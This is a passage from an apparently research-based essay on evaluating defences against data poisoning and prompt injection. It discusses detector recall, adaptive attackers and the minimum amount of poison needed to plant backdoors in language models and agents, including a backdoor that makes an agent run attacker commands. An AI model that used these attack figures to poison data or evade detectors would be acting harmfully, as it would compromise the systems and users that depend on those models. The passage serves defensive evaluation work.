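| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
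| Sheltron | 20.1% | 26.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 7.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

New attack templates made little difference to recall, which was higher on the shifted set than on the matched set for 10 of the 15 detectors and never fell by more than eight points. Recall changed far more when the detectors were tested on new kinds of data. PIGuard had the highest recall on BIPIA but caught almost nothing in the matched AgentDojo set.

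Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the detectors in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For recall, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. For the false positive rate, it was 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and Liu concludes that false positive behaviour carries over between them. The ranking carries over better than the rates do, since Prismor's false positive rate was seven times as high on τ-bench as on AgentDojo.

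False positive rates on ordinary text did not predict the rates on AgentDojo's harmless outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of those outputs. PIGuard flagged a message confirming that a password had been updated.

PIGuard's training data helps explain its results. It included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of these contained the attack texts in Liu's main BIPIA test, but the same researchers wrote both sets of attacks, and both were inserted into the same kinds of content. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. This didn't help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the outputs with one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs with an unfamiliar one. Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on both agent datasets. Liu found no overlap between these datasets and its training data, but its developers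 had trained it on similar-looking tool outputs.

Guardian's main result has the same limitation as PIGuard's result on BIPIA. Li and colleagues created the training and test attacks by the same method and from the same collection of audiobooks, so the 95.2% recall measures how well Guardian detects a kind of attack it was trained on, in data from the same source.

### Easy and hard victims

An average over victims can also be misleading. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks on image classifiers. The attacker makes barely visible changes to 1% of the training images so that the model gives one chosen test image a particular wrong label. The researchers targeted 100 photos of planes, tried to make the model give each photo each of nine wrong labels, and repeated each of these 900 attacks eight times. The average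 success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks worked every time and 17.4% worked less than 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues propose four measures of how vulnerable an image is, none of which requires an actual attack:

- **Ergodic prediction accuracy** is how often a clean model labels the image correctly during training, averaged over many training runs. Images that the model often gets wrong should be easier to attack.
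- **Dominant prediction score** is the share of those predictions that agree on the most common label. It can be used when the true label is unknown.
- **Poisoning distance** is the smallest single training step towards the attacker's label that makes the clean model give that label.
- **Poison budget lower bound** is an estimate, based on a theorem, of the smallest share of poisoned data that could produce such a changed model.

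To test the first measure, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 images in each class with the highest accuracy during training and the 50 with the lowest. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time in the high-accuracy group and 93.8% in the low-accuracy group. Poisoning may not explain all of this gap, because a clean model already gives some images the label the attacker wants. They excluded 1,135 such cases out of 9,000 from a later comparison.

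The gap also depends on the strength of the attack. When the attacker altered 1% of the training data, attacks on dog photos nearly always succeeded in both groups. At 0.1%, the success rates were 26.3% and 66.2%.

The measure is less useful for typical images. Among 200 randomly chosen photos from one class, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for one attack method and −0.51 for another. On TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the images predicted to be easiest to attack were sometimes the hardest.

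Jagielski and colleagues had already noticed that their attack harmed some groups much more than others, and Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for the reason in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They measured how hard a group was to attack by taking the number of poisoned examples needed to make a model misclassify half of the group and dividing it by the number of clean training examples. In one artificial dataset with two clearly separated classes, this ratio ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

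They then attacked 2,736 groups in census data on income. Neither a group's size nor the model's accuracy on it was strongly related to how hard the group was to attack, although the impossibility theorem might suggest that small groups are the easiest targets. A better predictor was how much worse the model had to fit the clean data overall before it failed on the group. Groups were easier to attack when the model could fail on them and still fit the rest of the data well.

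Recorded attributes were poor predictors of how difficult a group was to attack. Among low-earning women in clerical jobs, the difficulty was 2% for those listed as "unmarried" and 7% for those listed as "not in family", although the two groups were of similar size and the clean model classified both perfectly. The study covers only linear models, which are much simpler than the networks in voice systems.

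Both studies measure how easy a victim is to attack, not how easy the attack is to detect. For voice accounts, attacks on easy victims may also be harder to detect. An attacker who sounds like the victim ends up closer to the stored average, and Guardian detected as few as 27% of such cases.

### Reporting the worst case beside the average

A test of poisoned accounts should therefore report recall for each type of attack and each group of victims, with the lowest figure beside the average. Guardian's 95.2% would then appear next to the 13.6% for cloned voices. The test should also report the false positive rate for each group of normal users.

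Sometimes a defence scores well against several kinds of attack. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tested a detector of poisoned training examples for models that summarise text. For one model, BART-Large, recall was 94% for examples that added toxic language, 93% for reversed sentiment, 90% for false facts and 88% for demographic bias.

Each combination of attack and victim group needs enough poisoned accounts to measure recall reliably. Five types of attack and four groups make 20 combinations, so 100 accounts in each would mean 2,000 in total. In smaller tests, the lowest measured recall tends to be below the true recall. For example, if true recall is 90% in all 20 combinations and each has only 20 poisoned accounts, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 75% by chance. Researchers should give a confidence interval for the worst result and test that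 combination again with new accounts.

However, no list of attacks is complete. ISO/IEC points out in its standard that fake fingerprints can differ in material, thickness, moisture and age, so tens of thousands of types are possible. It also warns against assuming that error rates measured on one set of fakes apply to another.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows which cases a detector misses will choose those, so the lowest recall matters more to him than the average. He may also design a new attack against that detector. Recall measured on fixed attacks is therefore an upper estimate, as Liu acknowledges for the figures above. The false positive rates don't have this problem because they come from harmless data.

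In the test by Thota and Nilizadeh, the detector's recall (the share of poisoned examples it caught) fell from 90.4% to 73.8% against an attack designed with knowledge of the detector. Precision fell only from 89.2% to 84.6%, so an operator who reviewed only flagged examples might not have noticed the drop in recall.

Other defences have failed more completely. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study in which researchers bypassed 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and another in which researchers bypassed all eight defences they tested.

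Attacks that a detector misses can succeed about as often as those it catches. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), prompt injections that two detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for those they caught.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered attackers who adapt. Its introduction says this "almost never" happens, which doesn't fit that count. But a test against an adaptive attacker is informative only if the simulated attacker seriously tries to beat the defence.

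*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on defences for Google's language model, recommends optimising attacks with the defence in place. Researchers should do this separately for each defence, since an attack designed for one may fail against another for reasons unrelated to security. They also need to state what the attacker knows and how many attempts he gets. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, the adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds.

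The defender's settings should stay fixed once the attack begins. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, one detector had an ROC area of 0.000 when the attacker planted five texts. Reversing its scores would have made it look perfect, but the researchers did not reverse them because that would have tuned the detector on the attack.

An attack that changes nothing avoids detection but doesn't achieve its goal, so a test of the enrolment attack should also count only accounts that the attacker can open and the victim can still use. The attacker's share of the data should be the same as in the fixed test, so that the two recall figures are comparable.

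Simple attacks still belong in the test. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks, succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence, compatibility clustering.

A real attacker with more time or a better idea might succeed where the simulated one fails, so recall against an adaptive attacker is also an upper estimate, though usually a more realistic one.

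### When attackers have less access

Some object that such tests give the attacker more access than most real attackers have. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training method, and can alter existing training images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have no control over the clean data, and that attacks work much less well when the attacker has to develop them on a substitute model. Kamel and colleagues make a similar objection to the voice attack.

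Limited access makes some attacks less likely, but recall measured on fixed attacks is still not a safe estimate. Guardian's design is public, and Mohammadi and colleagues have already rebuilt it. An attacker could also learn from whether the service suspends an account he has tampered with. But he would have to intercept another customer's enrolment for each attempt, so he would probably get few attempts.

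A realistic test for a voice service would use an attacker who knows the general design but has only a few attempts. Researchers could report the result between those for fixed attacks and for an attacker with full knowledge. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* includes another useful case, an attacker who prepares on a different system and cannot query the target.

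## Does catching most poisoned accounts prevent the harm?

The harm a defence prevents depends on the share of poisoned accounts it catches and on how much harm the rest can still do. In voice login, each poisoned account harms only its owner. In a recommender system or a language model, everyone's data trains one shared model, so the poisoned data that the defence misses has a combined effect on that model.

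### Separate accounts and shared models

If an attacker poisons 1,000 voice accounts and Guardian catches 95.2% of them, 48 remain. For separate accounts like these:

- Accounts the attacker can open = poisoned accounts × (1 − recall) × attack success rate on the missed accounts

If the attacker can log in to the missed accounts at the 89.5% rate measured for Deep Speaker on LibriSpeech, he can use about 43 of the 48. The true number may be higher, because Guardian tends to miss attackers who sound like their victims, and a similar voice should make it easier to log in. Each additional poisoned account caught protects one more customer, so raising recall from 90% to 95% halves the harm. A scoring formula with a fixed penalty per missed account suits this case.

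It doesn't suit a shared model if the attack needs a minimum amount of poison to work. Below the minimum, missed items do almost nothing. Above it, the attack can affect everyone who uses the model. To keep the surviving poison below the minimum, a defence needs:

- Recall > 1 − minimum / number of poisoned items submitted

The same recall of 95% can therefore prevent all of the harm or none of it, depending on how much poison the attacker submits.

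### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The backdoor worked if the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

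The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but never worked reliably with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. The team tried only three amounts, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

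Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough to cause the harm and an attacker submits 5,000. A filter with 95% recall leaves 250, so the attack still succeeds. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the attack.

| Poisoned documents submitted | Left by a filter with 95% recall | Recall that leaves 250 | Recall that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 75% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 95% | 98% |
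| 50,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Small errors in measured recall matter a great deal when the number of poisoned documents the filter misses is close to the minimum the attack needs. If a filter catches 380 of 400 poisoned documents in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 92.4% to 96.7%. Out of 5,000 poisoned documents, it would miss between about 160 and 380, so you can't tell from this test whether the attack would work.

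The calculation also assumes that the filter misses documents more or less at random. If it always misses one style of document, an attacker who uses only that style needs just 250 documents.

### Can an attacker submit enough?

A filter with 95% recall forces attackers to submit 20 times as much poison to get the same amount through. Whether this stops them depends on how easily they can produce and place that much.

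Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many poisoned comments on public web pages would reach a language model's training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then simulated replacing those comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through standard data-preparation software. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and filters for language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages that still contained them.

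An attempt on a random page has a 0.13% chance of success, so placing 250 poisoned documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, or about 6,300 if the attacker tries only pages with comments. Graf and colleagues consider these numbers feasible with automated commenting, but they didn't test this on live websites, where spam protection might block many attempts.

The language and quality filters remove 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reach them, but they also remove 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments. Their recall is high because they discard nearly all pages of both kinds. They are not designed to detect poison, and they barely distinguish it from ordinary comments.

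### Does every attack have a sharp minimum?

The minimum number of poisoned examples varies with the attack and the training method. Souly and colleagues also studied fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. Changing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the model, reduced that number from 90 to 20.

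*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes tests on adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. Five poisoned examples produced no working backdoor, 15 to 20 produced a partial one, and 25 produced a complete one. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent leak passwords. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often did from about 1,000. Near the boundary, changing only the random seed could change the success rate from 23% to 99.7%.

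An operator therefore can't take 250 as a safety limit. In its account of the research, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor that makes an AI agent download and run the attacker's program. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, 92.7% of requests led the largest model to run the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

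They then reduced the amount of poison for a weaker version of the attack, triggered by a rare string of characters. By my calculation from their figures, 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 documents.

 ​The table gives the results, which come from a single training run for each amount.

| Poisoned share of the data | Approximate number of documents | Requests on which the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries |
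|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

A filter with 90% recall would move this attack from the first row to the second and prevent most of the harm. Raising recall to 99.5% would move it to the third row, with no clear further benefit. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is only about six requests in 1,000 and is probably chance. There is no sharp minimum level of poisoning here, and a small risk remains even at the lowest level. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall", and they put more hope in checking an agent's commands before they run.

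The 2,500 documents are ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed, but they are much shorter, so the two sets contain similar amounts of text (about 500,000 and 420,000 tokens). Researchers should therefore report how much text a filter misses as well as how many documents, especially if it tends to miss long ones.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why a small share of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. It calculates how strong the trigger must be as the poisoned share shrinks, where strength is how much the trigger changes each input. Success depends on share × strength² in a simple linear model, and on share × strength⁴ in a model that learns its own features. A filter with 95% recall cuts the share to about a twentieth. To compensate, the attacker must make the trigger about 4.5 times stronger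 (√20) in the linear model, but only about 2.1 times stronger in the model that learns features. The proof covers only a single artificial neuron. The required strength also still rises as the share falls, so the proof explains why success might depend only weakly on the share, but not why a constant number of poisoned examples would be enough.

Later training can also weaken an attack that got past the filter. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival. In their largest model, the poison raised this preference by 19.0 points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues cut the success of their German backdoor to below 30% with about 100 corrective examples. Those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, so the operator would need to know what kind of behaviour to correct. In the study by Hu and colleagues,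 the backdoor survived clean training that did not target the planted command.

### When one missed item is enough

Many defences compare new data with a small set of examples that the operator trusts. A single poisoned item in that set can disable the defence. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a leading detector of poisoned images, which used 100 trusted images. The detector found 99.95% of the poisoned images when the trusted set was clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Discarding images at random would have found 50% on average.

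Poisoned data also weakened other defences. One method for removing backdoors from trained models reduced attack success from 97.4% to 12.6%, but only to 81.8% when eight of its 1,000 trusted images were poisoned. Checking the images by hand was unreliable. People spotted many false labels but did little better than chance when the attacker had changed the images slightly and left the labels correct.

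Zeng and colleagues proposed a way to pick a clean set from poisoned data. A model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones, so their method looks for the split of the data where a model trained on one part does worst on the other. It then selects examples from the part that appears clean. In tests against a wide range of attacks, every example it selected was clean.

Defences still depend on trusted examples. The SCR detector of Yang and colleagues, for example, needs 300 trusted images for CIFAR-10. If an operator drew 300 images at random from data with 1% poison, the chance that all were clean would be only 5%. If a filter had first removed 95% of the poison, the chance would be about 86%, leaving a one-in-seven risk of poison in the next defence's trusted set.

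### What attack success rate leaves out

Measuring whether the attack still works, instead of counting the poisoned accounts caught, also has problems. *Prevented is Not Protected* examines them in systems that answer from retrieved documents, where the attacker plants documents supporting a particular false answer. For each question, the researchers compared four answers, produced with and without the planted documents and, in each case, with and without a defence.

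In one test of 100 questions, with one planted document per question, the false answer appeared in 60 responses without a filter. With the TrustRAG filter, it disappeared from 20 of those responses but appeared in 20 others, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would have shown 20 successes and missed the 20 new failures.

That total was misleading too, because the researchers had searched only for the text of the false answer. When they read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only six of the 20 new failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the system mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. A language model that judged whether each response endorsed the false answer counted 35 successful attacks without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

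The scoring method can also change which defence looks better. On another set of 100 questions, a text search found the false answer in 46 responses with TrustRAG and 42 with another defence, KeywordAgg. The judge counted 7 with TrustRAG and 20 with KeywordAgg. In a check against human verdicts on 95 responses, the judge gave no definite verdict on 26 and agreed with people on 64 of the other 69.

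A system that never gives a clear answer would have a low attack success rate, so a low rate doesn't show that a system is still useful. The judge could not classify 147 of TrustRAG's 200 responses to questions without planted documents as correct or incorrect. It is therefore still unknown how much the defence worsens answers for ordinary users.

The study also found that detection depended heavily on the number of planted documents. When set to flag 1% of clean cases, the two detectors that measure contrast among the retrieved texts each stopped 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted document per question. With five documents per question, they stopped none of 96. Even when set to flag 20% of clean cases, no detector in the study stopped more than four of those 96.

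A filter that removed four of the five planted documents would have 80% recall, but attacks would still succeed about 60% of the time, down from 96%. This estimate comes from the one-document test, where 60 of 100 attacks succeeded. In all 96 successful attacks with five documents, at least one of the documents was enough to produce the false answer on its own.

### Testing the system after the defence has acted

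A benchmark should therefore report attack success after the defence has acted, beside recall and the false positive rate. For voice accounts, researchers can let the attacker try to log in to every account that the detector left active. For a shared model, they have to train it again. Four versions of the training data are useful:

- the poisoned data without a defence, to confirm that the attack works
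- the poisoned data after filtering, to measure the attack success that remains
- the same data with only the poison removed, to show what a perfect filter would achieve
- clean data after filtering, to measure the damage when there is no attack

Yang and colleagues carried out much of this test. Their main comparison used only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defence. After they filtered the data with SCR and retrained the models, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three image collections. Overall accuracy was within 0.3 points of the result with a perfect filter.

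That average is small, but the loss on the class the attacker targeted was 2.3 to 3.6 points. Researchers should therefore measure accuracy separately for the groups that lose the most data, such as the worst-affected source in the TraceGuard test.

Researchers still need to measure recall, because attack success after filtering applies only to the amount of poison tested. They can also increase that amount until the attack works again, and report the smallest attack that succeeds. They should give detection results for each set-up as well. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), one detector found no poisoned images in any of five runs of one set-up, even though the backdoor worked. According to the paper, its combined detection score alone would have hidden this failure.

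If a filter stops an attack by deleting all data from a small group of users, including the honest ones, the model may fail for that group much as the attacker intended.
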